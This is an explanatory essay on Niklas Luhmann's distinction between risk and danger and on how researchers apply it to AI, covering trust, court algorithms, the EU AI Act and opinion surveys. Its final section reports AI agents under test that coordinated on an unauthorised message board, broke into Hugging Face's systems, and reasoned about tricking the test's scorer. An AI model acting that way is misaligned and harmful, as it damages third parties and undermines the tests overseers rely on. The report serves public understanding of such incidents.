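# Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger, and the argument that AI risks are imposed on the public

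## What Luhmann meant by risk and danger

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risk from danger by what a possible future harm is attributed to. The harm is a risk when an observer attributes it to a decision of the person or organisation concerned, and a danger when the observer attributes it to something outside them, such as the weather or other people's decisions. The same accident can therefore be a risk to those who decide and a danger to those who live with the result, which is why some writers have applied the terms to artificial intelligence.

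Luhmann (1927–1998) studied law and spent ten years as an administrative lawyer before he turned to sociology, which he taught at the University of Bielefeld from 1968 until he retired. His main work on risk and danger is *Soziologie des Risikos* (1991), published in English in 1993 as *Risk: A Sociological Theory*.

### Why safety is the wrong opposite

Most people would name safety as the opposite of risk, and insurers and engineers work on that footing. The sociologist Klaus Peter Japp (2000), in *Risiko*, an introduction to the field that builds on Luhmann's theory, gives their standard formula:

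R = W × S

Here R is the risk, W the probability of a harmful event (*Wahrscheinlichkeit*) and S the size of the damage (*Schaden*). A lower R means more safety. Insurers estimate W and S from past experience with very large groups, such as all motorists or everyone born in a certain year.

Luhmann did not object to the arithmetic, but he did not think a sociologist could start from it. He notes in *Pojem rizika* ("The Concept of Risk") that psychologists had found people do not calculate the way the statisticians' theory requires. The larger problem is the word "safety". *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his theory, gives the example of a motorist who drives slowly to avoid an accident but may arrive late, lose time needed for other things, or get hit by someone in more of a hurry. Turning down an opportunity is also a decision, and the forgone gain can prove to be the loss that matters.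 If every option carries a possible loss, none of them is safe, so Luhmann concluded that safety could not serve as the other half of a distinction with risk, and he put danger in its place.

Replacing the old pair with the new one shifts the question from how likely and how bad a harm is to whose decision, if anyone's, would have brought it about. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first published in 1988, Luhmann (2000) explicitly bases the distinction on whether the possible disappointment depends on one's own earlier behaviour, regardless of its probability, so a very unlikely harm can be a risk and a nearly certain one can be a danger.

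### How a harm gets its label

For Luhmann, whether a possible harm is a risk or a danger depends on what an observer thinks would cause it. The observer may be the person deciding, a neighbour, a court or a newspaper. If the observer attributes the harm to a party's own decision, and the harm would not occur without that decision, it is a risk to that party. If the observer attributes it to anything else, it is a danger.

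Luhmann's *Risk* defines risk as the possibility of triggering unexpected, unlikely and harmful consequences through a decision that observers can attribute to a decision-maker. The decision-maker need not have thought of the harm beforehand. Others can attribute it to the decision afterwards, so ignoring a problem does not avoid the risk. Failing to act can also count as a decision if it is clear enough what someone ought to have done.

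Luhmann calls this second-order observation, which means observing how other observers draw their distinctions. Watching a river rise is first-order observation, while noting that half the townspeople blame the rain and half blame the company that runs the dam is second-order observation. Only a second-order observer can say that the flood is a danger to the town and a risk to the company, or notice that the company disagrees.

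Luhmann's definition of danger covers harm from any outside source, whether an earthquake or the factory next door. Harm from other people's decisions is therefore only one kind of danger, though it is the kind that leads to political conflict, because people can petition whoever made the decision. Even earthquake damage can count as a risk if a family knowingly builds on a fault line, since an observer may well attribute the collapse of the house to the family's decision to build there.

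The stock example of such a change is the umbrella. Before people invented umbrellas, getting wet in the rain was a danger, something that simply happened to them. Now a person who gets wet has usually left an umbrella at home, so the soaking follows from a decision, which makes it a risk by Luhmann's definition. Carrying the umbrella also involves a risk, because one can lose it.

Luhmann found the same shift on a larger scale in European history. In the Bible, the Last Judgement arrives as a surprise. By the late Middle Ages, under the influence of the confessional, people had begun to see it as the foreseeable result of how they had lived, so that a sinner risked salvation. Japp describes a parallel change in commerce. From the twelfth century, the growth of long-distance trade and insurance led people to attribute losses less often to providence and more often to the merchant who had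 sent out the ship. Luhmann regarded the replacement of danger by risk as one of the main structural changes of modern society. Marriage, schooling, savings and careers all came to look like choices that people could get wrong.

Suppose a government builds and runs a nuclear power plant near a national border. For the government, a meltdown is a risk, because it can attribute the meltdown to its own decision, in which it weighed that possibility against the value of the electricity. For a family across the border who had no part in the decision, the same meltdown, with the same probability and fallout, is a danger. Citizens of the country that built the plant are harder to classify. Their elected representatives approved it, so an observer may say that the society as a whole took a risk, but a resident who voted against it will see a danger imposed by the government.

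### English usage

Ordinary English uses the two words more loosely than Luhmann does. People speak of "the risk to residents" without considering who made the decision, and philosophers use "imposed risk" for a chance of harm that one party creates for another without that party's consent. Luhmann would call both of these dangers to the people exposed. Boholm (2012), in *The Semantic Distinction Between "Risk" and "Danger"*, tested how closely usage follows his distinction. The study examined who acts and who suffers when people use the two words as nouns and as verbs in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of English.

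The result was mixed. English speakers commonly use both nouns for bad outcomes of somebody's action, so "danger" is not limited to events like storms and earthquakes. The verbs differ more sharply. Someone who *risks* something both acts and may suffer, whereas someone who *endangers* acts in a way that may harm another. Speakers also tend to use "risk", but not "danger", for rational and goal-directed action. Boholm concluded that the findings confirm Luhmann's analysis "to some extent". Boholm's doctoral thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, gives a more reserved summary, saying that the findings partly support and partly contradict the assumption that risk presupposes decision-making and danger does not.

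That assumption is cruder than Luhmann's position, however. For him, a danger is a possible harm that observers do not attribute to a decision of the party in danger. The harm may result from someone else's decision or, as with an earthquake, from no one's. On this reading, the finding about the nouns is only weak evidence against his distinction, and the contrast between the verbs *risk* and *endanger* matches it almost exactly. A corpus can show whether English readers are likely to understand the words as Luhmann meant them, and with the nouns they often will not, but it cannot refute his definition.

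### Decision-makers and those affected

In the reactor example, observers attribute the decision to some people, while others may bear its harms without having taken part in it. Luhmann called the first group decision-makers and the second those affected. A person moves between these positions all day long, and judges a possible harm differently when it follows from their own choice. A smoker, for example, accepts the hazard of cigarettes but objects to polluted air, even when told that the cigarettes may well do more damage. The glossary, which uses this example, treats the reaction as normal.

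According to the publisher's summary of *Risk*, Luhmann's thesis is that the gap between decision-makers and those affected has been growing, with more people excluded from decisions whose consequences they must bear. He also thought that explanation would not close this gap. In the glossary's account, no rational argument can convince those affected that the risk, which for them is a danger, is negligible. Showing people who live near the site of a planned power station that an accident is unlikely will not make the station acceptable to them, because they object to somebody else having made the decision.

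On Luhmann's account, further research does not help either, and may make matters worse. Each new study reveals circumstances that nobody had considered, which makes people aware of more ways the decision could go wrong. When a safety test finds a fault, the operator can repair it, but the neighbours also learn of one more thing that someone else has to decide on their behalf.

Japp reports a good deal of evidence consistent with this strong claim. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, puzzled that the public rejected technologies that looked safe on paper, tried to infer which risks people would accept from those they had already accepted. Critics soon objected that a risk people have accepted is not necessarily acceptable. Psychologists then asked people directly and found that their judgements depend heavily on whether a risk is voluntary and whether it could be catastrophic. Many people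 think flying is more dangerous than driving, though statistics show the opposite, partly because they can do nothing about the plane and believe they drive better than average. Japp also borrows the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's idea of a catastrophe threshold, beyond which people refuse to consider probabilities because they find the outcome itself intolerable.

Japp's main case is the long dispute over whether the Krümmel nuclear plant in Germany caused leukaemia. The people directly affected agreed with one another, while nearly everyone else, including the experts, disagreed. Japp places these residents beyond the catastrophe threshold. But the case is an imperfect test of Luhmann's claim, because the experts never offered the residents an agreed set of facts to reject. The psychological studies show that people care about choice and control, but not that nobody ever changes their mind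 after hearing the numbers, or that a vote or an offer of compensation would leave the residents unmoved. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that information alone does not turn someone else's decision into one's own, so a dispute about who decided can continue even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Trust and confidence

Luhmann used different words for two situations in which people have to rely on others. One is trust, a choice to rely on someone despite a risk. A buyer trusts the seller of a used car, and parents trust a babysitter. They could have declined and gone without the car or the evening out, and if things go badly they will blame themselves for the choice. Luhmann counted such a choice as trust only if the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, one simply calculates and goes ahead.

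Confidence is an expectation people hold when they have no alternative to consider, or don't think of considering one. People go for a Sunday walk confident that cars will stay on the road and that politicians will try to avoid a war. If they are disappointed, they blame something outside themselves, which is why confidence is linked to danger and trust to risk.

Elections can also turn confidence in a government into something closer to trust, at least, Luhmann remarks, for those whose party wins. It becomes mere confidence again when voters come to believe that voting makes no difference. Individuals have hardly any choice about taking part in the large systems of modern society, such as the economy, law and politics. Nobody decides whether to take part in a money economy, for example. According to Luhmann, someone who has lost confidence in such a system can only be unhappy and complain.

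Losing trust and losing confidence have different effects. When people lose trust, they hold back from acting. They put off seeing a doctor, for example, or don't invest in industry. Luhmann mentions wealthy Brazilians who instead built superfluous apartment blocks for other wealthy Brazilians. When people lose confidence, they feel alienated and may withdraw into smaller worlds of their own, but the system may continue much as before for the time being. Customers can refuse to buy a product they distrust, but people endangered by a decision made elsewhere have no equivalent way to refuse.

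Frederiksen, in *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, interviewed people about trust in their relations with others and found that trust and risk were better understood as different ways of handling uncertainty than as parts of a single decision. The interviewees worked to contain thoughts of risk so that trust could survive. This is some evidence against Luhmann's picture of trust as a gamble that one knowingly accepts. The study dealt with trust between people, so it does not test what Luhmann wrote about confidence in systems that nobody can leave.

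### Beck's risk society

English-speaking readers are more likely to know Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who coined the phrase "risk society". Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, argued that advanced industrial societies produce risks as systematically as they produce wealth, and that conflicts over who gets the risks now overlap with the older conflicts over who gets the wealth. He contrasted the personal risks Columbus ran when he sailed with the global dangers created by nuclear fission. Kaufmann and Wichum (2016), in *Risk and Security*, argue that Beck and Luhmann differed over why modern society is preoccupied with risk. Beck attributed this to the catastrophic potential of modern technology, and Luhmann to the constant need to decide about a future that nobody can know. Luhmann complained that Beck wrote mostly about technology, when people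 also run risks in financial markets and in marriage. According to Klaus Rasborg, Beck later adopted the distinction between risk and danger to separate voluntary hazards from involuntary ones.

### No standard of acceptable harm

Two features of Luhmann's account limit what anyone can build on it. First, the labels depend on the observer. Luhmann denied that "risk" and "danger" name facts about which people can only be right or wrong. He thought the same of "decision", because the decision-maker or onlookers attribute an event to an intention. Second, such attributions are unstable. Two parties may agree on who decided as long as all goes well, then disagree once something goes wrong. The decision-maker then says that others shared the responsibility, or that the right information never arrived in time. The harm itself does not depend on the observer, since fallout injures people whatever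 anyone calls it.

Luhmann's account is also descriptive, and he deliberately left out any standard for how much harm is acceptable or who may expose whom to it. He argued that when people cannot agree on who caused what, appeals to "reasonable standards" become ineffective, because each side will find its own standard reasonable. He was also wary of sociologists who criticise society as if they stood outside it. He ended his essay on trust with the hope that clearer concepts may help people to see what is happening, but he expressly did not claim that they would prevent it.

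So one can accept all of Luhmann's analysis and still approve of the reactor at the border. Calling the meltdown a danger to the family next door means that someone attributes it to a decision the family did not make. The claim that the government wrongs the family needs a further premise from moral or political philosophy, for instance that nobody may expose others to serious harm without their agreement. Luhmann did write about legitimacy in a 1969 book on legal and political procedures, but there he asked how people come to accept decisions as binding.

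## How researchers have applied the distinction to AI

Researchers who apply Luhmann's distinction to AI have mostly written about systems that score, sort or assess people. In an early example, Selke (2019) argued in a lecture for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education that the spread of scoring would expose more people to new dangers. Selke attributed risks to particular people or institutions, and dangers only to the gods, nature or fate. Luhmann's definition of danger is broader because it also covers harm from other people's decisions, such as a bank's decision to score its customers. Later studies mainly discuss dangers that come from such decisions.

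### Asking people to trust AI

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) question the effort to make AI "trustworthy". Engineers and regulators have drawn up lists of requirements, such as robustness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. They tend to assume that people will, and should, trust a system that meets every requirement. This conceptual paper reviews what historians, philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have written about trust, and presents no new data.

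The paper argues from Luhmann's distinction that practitioners who use AI take a risk, because they decide whether to use it and whether to follow its recommendations. The people subject to the results, whom data protection law calls data subjects, make neither decision, so a bad result is a danger to them. Luhmann linked trust to risk and confidence to danger, so the paper concludes that expecting data subjects to trust AI is meaningless. As citizens, however, they can question the institutions that use it. For example, a student at a university where everyone reads and writes with AI tools can ask whether the education is still any good.

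The paper's main example of justified distrust is a health insurer that uses software to estimate how likely a person is to develop various illnesses, then raises the premium or refuses cover. Even if independent agencies had certified that the software met every requirement, the customer would probably still distrust it. The insurer has a financial motive to overestimate the likelihood of illness, even if it does not do so. The customer cannot see how the software works, and may also think that no machine should make such a serious decision. The paper does not discuss the case in Luhmann's terms, but in those terms the insurer takes a risk, such as losing a lawsuit, and the customer faces a danger. Certification may reduce the danger, but it does not give the customer any part in the decision.

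Calling trust "meaningless" when people have no choice is too strong outside Luhmann's vocabulary. In ordinary English, a prisoner can trust a prison doctor they did not choose. Paaßen and colleagues also need a wider sense of "trust". If data subjects cannot trust AI because they have nothing to decide, they cannot refuse to trust it either, yet Paaßen and colleagues recommend "healthy distrust" to them. They avoid the problem by defining healthy distrust as a wary attitude, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that when people have no choice, their trust makes no difference to what they can do.

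In the paper's account, people take a risk only if they foresee the possible harm, a condition Luhmann did not set. On both views, a sixteenth-century sailor who knows about pirates and sails anyway takes a risk, while an enslaved man forced aboard faces a danger. But according to the paper, a sailor who had never heard of pirates would not be taking a risk either. By the same reasoning, a company that never looked for faults in its software would not have taken a risk by selling it.

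### Appeal and exit

The people affected often have something to decide, though the inference about trust assumes they don't. An insurance customer, for example, may be able to appeal against a score or buy a policy elsewhere.

If a rival insurer offers similar cover at a similar price without using the software, a customer who knows this and stays has made a decision, and an observer can attribute a later overcharge to that decision. The danger has become at least partly a risk, and even in Luhmann's terms it now makes sense to say that the customer trusts the insurer. But if every insurer uses such software, or the customer is already ill and nobody else will insure them, the right to leave changes very little. Paaßen and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that workplace rules or the terms of a welfare application may force people to follow results they distrust, and that people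 may lose too much by doing without the software.

A right to appeal does less, because the customer still has no say in whether the insurer uses the software, so a wrong score remains a danger. The customer can decide whether to contest the score, but that decision brings a further risk, such as missing the deadline. Customers must also notice the harm before they can appeal. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that laws on discrimination and data protection help people only once they know that something has gone wrong. Opaque systems make this harder to detect and prove. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software gave them a low ranking cannot appeal it.

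Either right can also shift blame onto the people who hold it without making the harm any less likely, as with the umbrella. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of prenatal diagnosis. Once doctors offer it, expectant parents have to decide whether to have it, and ignoring the offer counts as a decision too. Similarly, an insurer that lets customers opt out of scoring can say that those who stayed in accepted the consequences, even if the opt-out was hard to find in the contract.

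### Algorithms in court

Courts are a good place to study the distinction because people can rarely choose their court. Hedler (2024), in *Risk and danger in the introduction of algorithms to courts*, imagines software putting a case in the wrong group. Brazilian courts already use software of this kind to group similar cases. For the court's IT staff, the error is a risk, because they influence which algorithm the court uses and how they test it. For the lawyer in the case, it is a danger, because the lawyer does not know enough about the algorithm to do anything about the error.

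If someone discovers a way of writing petitions that the software misclassifies less often, the lawyer can choose whether to use it. Misclassification then becomes a risk for the lawyer too, although the court has not changed its software. A lawyer who keeps to the old style may get the blame. The client, who neither chose the algorithm nor wrote the petition, still faces a danger.

Hedler uses the example to introduce a comparison of two documents. One is an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, adopted in 2018 by a commission of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. It sets out five principles and carries no penalties. The other is Resolution 332/2020 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts. The charter inspired the resolution, but the resolution contains rules that the Brazilian council can enforce. Hedler collected every passage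 in either text that used "risk" or a related term or dealt with possible future harm, and sorted the passages by theme.

Hedler concludes that such rules turn the unknown danger of algorithms into a risk that courts can manage. They do this by naming a harm and requiring someone to guard against it. If the harm then occurs, people can attribute it to a decision. The charter mostly does the naming. Its principle of non-discrimination, for example, implies that an algorithm might discriminate. The Brazilian resolution goes further:

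- It required courts to stop using a model if they could not remove its discriminatory bias.
- It barred software that estimates the chance of reoffending from suggesting a harsher outcome than the judge's.
- It made the developers of an algorithm responsible for its faults, a question the charter mostly avoids.

Once the council authorises a model, any harm the model causes follows from a decision. Both documents also treat not using algorithms as a possible loss.

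Opacity can make a danger look like a risk under control. Hedler cites research by Ugwudike on software that predicts reoffending. Its designers chose "race neutral" inputs to avoid discrimination, but the results were still racially biased. Ugwudike traced the problem to a lack of scrutiny over the choice of data and variables. A court using such software may believe it has the risk of bias under control, when the bias comes from choices that somebody else made and the court cannot see. In Hedler's view, the bias is still a danger from the court's standpoint.

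Here Hedler comes close to treating "danger" as another word for the unknown. But in Luhmann's sense of the word, a family living near a reactor may know a great deal about it and still be in danger. Strictly speaking, a court that adopts software it does not understand takes a risk, because observers can attribute the result to that choice. Opacity creates a danger for the court only if observers attribute the result to someone else, such as the developer who selected the data, whereas the bias is a danger for defendants in either case.

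The study compares two documents as they stood in 2023. Hedler did not observe courts at work, and the misclassified case is an illustration, so the study cannot show whether either document prevented errors.

### Trust in the AI Act

With its AI Act, the EU asks for trust on a much larger scale. One of the Act's stated aims is to promote "trustworthy" AI. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and mainly requires transparency for others, such as chatbots. In 2024 a sociologist working in Luhmann's tradition published a close reading of the Act's successive drafts and agreed text, a 2020 European Commission policy paper, and a set of ethics guidelines from 2019.

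She examined the documents along three dimensions that Luhmann distinguished in all communication: time, subject matter and social relations. She found a paradox in each dimension and attributed these paradoxes to the way the Act describes almost every possible harm as a harm to fundamental rights.

The paradox about time concerns legal certainty. Luhmann thought that law keeps some expectations stable even when people violate them. The Act uses fundamental rights as a fixed standard for judging AI, but lawmakers wrote it because AI might undermine those same rights. A law meant to provide certainty therefore implies that the legal future has become less certain. She concedes that this is less paradoxical than it sounds, because fundamental rights are principles that courts weigh against other interests, and the law has always allowed some restrictions of them.

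In the dimension of subject matter, it is difficult to tell whether a system is high-risk. Regulators of nuclear power could at least try to have experts estimate the chance of an accident before politicians decided whether to accept it. Under the AI Act the two steps merge, because the risks are to values, and people have to rank values to decide how serious those risks are. She finds none of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III implausible, but no rule explains why these uses are on the list and others are not. The Commission can add a use that poses an equal or greater risk, but the Act gives no method for comparing risks. Technical standards bodies then do much of the ranking, although they have no experience with fundamental rights.

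The third paradox, in the social dimension, is about trust. Under the Act, people are supposed to trust AI systems because the systems respect fundamental rights, but they need to trust them only because the systems may violate those rights. The Act even has a provision for high-risk systems that comply with all its rules and still present a risk (Article 67 in the text she read, Article 82 in the final Act).

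That circle may be acceptable. People trust a bridge because an engineer has inspected it, and the inspection is worth doing only because bridges can collapse. The circle becomes a problem if nobody independent does the inspecting. Orwat and colleagues note that under Article 43 of the Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

Her stronger objection, which does not depend on a paradox, is that most of the uses in Annex III involve a party with little choice, such as a student taking an exam or a person seeking asylum. People who trust take a chance on being wrong, so trust would make those affected decision-makers of a kind. But an employee whom software evaluates has the same options whether or not they trust it, so any harm from the evaluation is a danger to the employee, who may never notice an unfairly low rating. She reaches much the same conclusion as Paaßen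 and colleagues, but from the text of a law.

Her study deals only with documents. She predicted that the Act was unlikely to create the conditions for trustworthy AI, but she wrote before it entered into force, so she could not observe how employers or employees responded.

### The Act since 2024

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected by the postponement.

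Some employees may never get this protection. The requirements will not apply to a system in use before the new date unless its design changes significantly after that date. A private company could therefore keep rating its staff with software it installed in 2026 as long as nobody significantly redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

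The amending regulation gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The missed deadlines fit the sociologist's doubts about delegating so much to these bodies, but they do not show that disagreements over values caused the delay.

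The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law forbids the decision that would endanger these people, unless they have made it partly their own by consenting, so they do not have to trust anyone.

Chapter V of the final Act covers general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many different products. Providers of these models can follow a Code of Practice. The sociologist expected the drafters of such codes to work more openly than standards bodies, but to be no more systematic about ranking values. The European Parliament briefing reports that by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested standards for these models and was recommending the Code instead. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

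### Catastrophic risk from frontier models

None of the three studies examines catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The closest is the sociologist's discussion of Chapter V, which sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act's examples of systemic risk include disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. She treats these briefly, as further cases where someone has to judge which consequences are serious. She does not discuss how a company decides to build a frontier model. Hedler mentions human extinction only in an example about an asteroid, which is a risk to a space agency that might deflect it and a danger to an apple farmer.

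Work on advanced AI usually defines risk differently from Luhmann. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines it as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harmful events, much as insurers do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that researchers on existential risk use the word in both qualitative and quantitative senses, one of which is the probability of an unwanted event. These definitions leave out whose decision would cause the harm.

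Luhmann's definition sets no limit on the size of a harm, so it can cover a catastrophe. A developer that trains a model capable of causing one takes a risk, and people outside the company face a danger. This extends the three studies, though, and parts of them do not carry over. An insurance customer may be able to change insurers and a lawyer can learn a new way to write petitions, but people could not escape a worldwide catastrophe and might have nobody to appeal to. The developer's own leaders could also be among the victims, whereas an insurer's leaders are not harmed when it overcharges a customer. It may also be harder to agree on whose decision caused the harm. Orwat and colleagues observe that the risks of a general-purpose model spread through the products that others build on it, raising questions about who is responsible for the damage. The developer can blame the company that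 built the product, and that company can blame the developer or a user who misused it.

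## Evidence on who decides and who is exposed

People who apply Luhmann's distinction to AI usually assume that a few people make the decisions and that many others, who had no part in them, bear the harms. Researchers, pollsters and investigators have collected evidence that can be used to check this assumption, though they were not testing Luhmann's theory. They asked about responsibility, vulnerability and control, which are close to what Luhmann described but not identical to it.

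### What AI experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

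To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to design weapons or deceive people, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but every risk stayed at 5% or more.

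These percentages are averages of what experts believe, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate them, as an insurer would for motorists. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how far the average might move with a different panel of similar experts, not where the true chance probably lies. Individual experts disagreed sharply about catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. The 21.5% also includes outcomes that count as catastrophes because of large financial losses, so it is not the chance of a million deaths.

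The experts' ratings of seven groups, on a scale from 1 to 5, come closer to Luhmann's distinction than these probabilities do. AI users and "affected stakeholders" mostly had median scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions but may not use AI themselves. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. Companies that supply computing power and data usually scored 2.

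The ratings for responsibility were nearly the reverse. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for almost all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Affected stakeholders scored 2 or 3.

This resembles Luhmann's gap between decision-makers and those affected, but an actor can be responsible for addressing a problem without having decided to create it. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of having the means to address a risk, having an obligation to do so, and contributing to the harm. Only the last is close to Luhmann's idea of attributing a harm to a decision, and the experts gave a single rating for all three. A government could therefore have scored 5 because it has the power to regulate, without ever having approved an AI model.

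An observer might still call that government a decision-maker for failing to act, if it was clear what it should have done. With AI, people often disagree about what governments should do. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility are largely about values.

Developers can also blame others. The experts put competition between developers, or between states, among the five most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to society. Such a company can describe its rivals' haste as a danger to itself and say that they forced it to hurry too, while an outsider may see several companies that each decided to race.

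### Users and the public

Users fit the split between those who decide and those who are exposed less well than the rest of the public, because they partly choose their exposure. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and follows its bad advice has made a decision, so the harm is at least partly a risk in Luhmann's sense. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% of them had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

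But a person who decides to use a chatbot does not decide whether a bank will use AI to score their loan application or whether a developer will train a model that can attack computer networks. An earlier Pew report, *AI in Americans' lives*, found that 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it is used. People who feel they have no control will probably attribute any harm to somebody else and so see it as a danger. But Pew asked only about the use of AI, which covers anything from a photo app to an employer's hiring software, and not about decisions to build more capable models.

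Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* reports that a majority in the February survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. Good Faith Media adds that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. People were somewhat more hopeful about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. In June 2026 Pew surveyed another 3,488 American adults. According to SSRS, a polling firm, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

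The Next Web cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This gap fits Luhmann's claim that people judge a possible harm differently when it follows from their own choice. But the experts also know more about AI and may earn their living from it. Many of them also have no say in what the leading companies build.

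None of these figures shows whether people would accept a given chance of serious harm in return for the benefits of AI. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly and still oppose any law to slow it down. The surveys also cover only Americans, but a catastrophe could affect people anywhere.

### Voluntary and involuntary hazards

If people object to dangers partly because they did not choose them, they should tolerate involuntary hazards less than voluntary ones that are equally likely to kill them. Starr's 1969 study estimated that the public accepted hazards from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than involuntary hazards, such as those from electric power.

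In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people to rate 30 activities and technologies. The respondents considered most of the existing levels of risk too high, which supports Starr's critics. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary hazards, but also for hazards that were unfamiliar or hard to control. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later suggested that much of the apparent aversion to involuntary hazards may be an aversion to other things that tend to go with them, such as the possibility of a catastrophe or harm that is unfairly distributed.

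It is difficult to say whether people worry about AI because its risks are imposed on them. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be involuntary for nearly everyone, but it would also be unfamiliar, hard to control and very large. To isolate the effect of choice, a researcher would have to describe the same AI hazard to two groups and tell only one group that it could opt out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

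In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Several parties have publicly attributed the harm to different causes.

OpenAI decided to run a cybersecurity test on models that did not have all the safeguards of its public products. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company also let some of these models reason for far longer than its customers' models can, on problems that may have been impossible to solve. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and the company did not learn of its agents' attack until about a week later.

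Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials for its services. The company had to rebuild some of its machines and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that five customer datasets were accessed. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

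The break-in was clearly a danger to the customers, because they had no part in the test and could not have known about it. It was also a danger to Hugging Face, but the company later fixed a weakness in its own systems, so an observer could attribute some of the harm to its earlier security decisions. An observer who attributes the break-in to the decision to run the test will call it a risk for OpenAI.

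OpenAI has changed how it assigns responsibility for the Hugging Face hack. In July it blamed two of its models, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. In August it called the incident a warning that, without proper safeguards, agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That wording attributes the actions to the agents but leaves room to blame the safeguards, and OpenAI admitted that with hindsight it could have responded earlier to some of the signs. By November it was also pointing to the rest of the industry, with a spokesperson telling the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI,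 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. METR read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. Forlini reports that it asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the break-in began in May. An investigation limited to that week was likely to reveal more about the agents than about OpenAI's earlier decisions.

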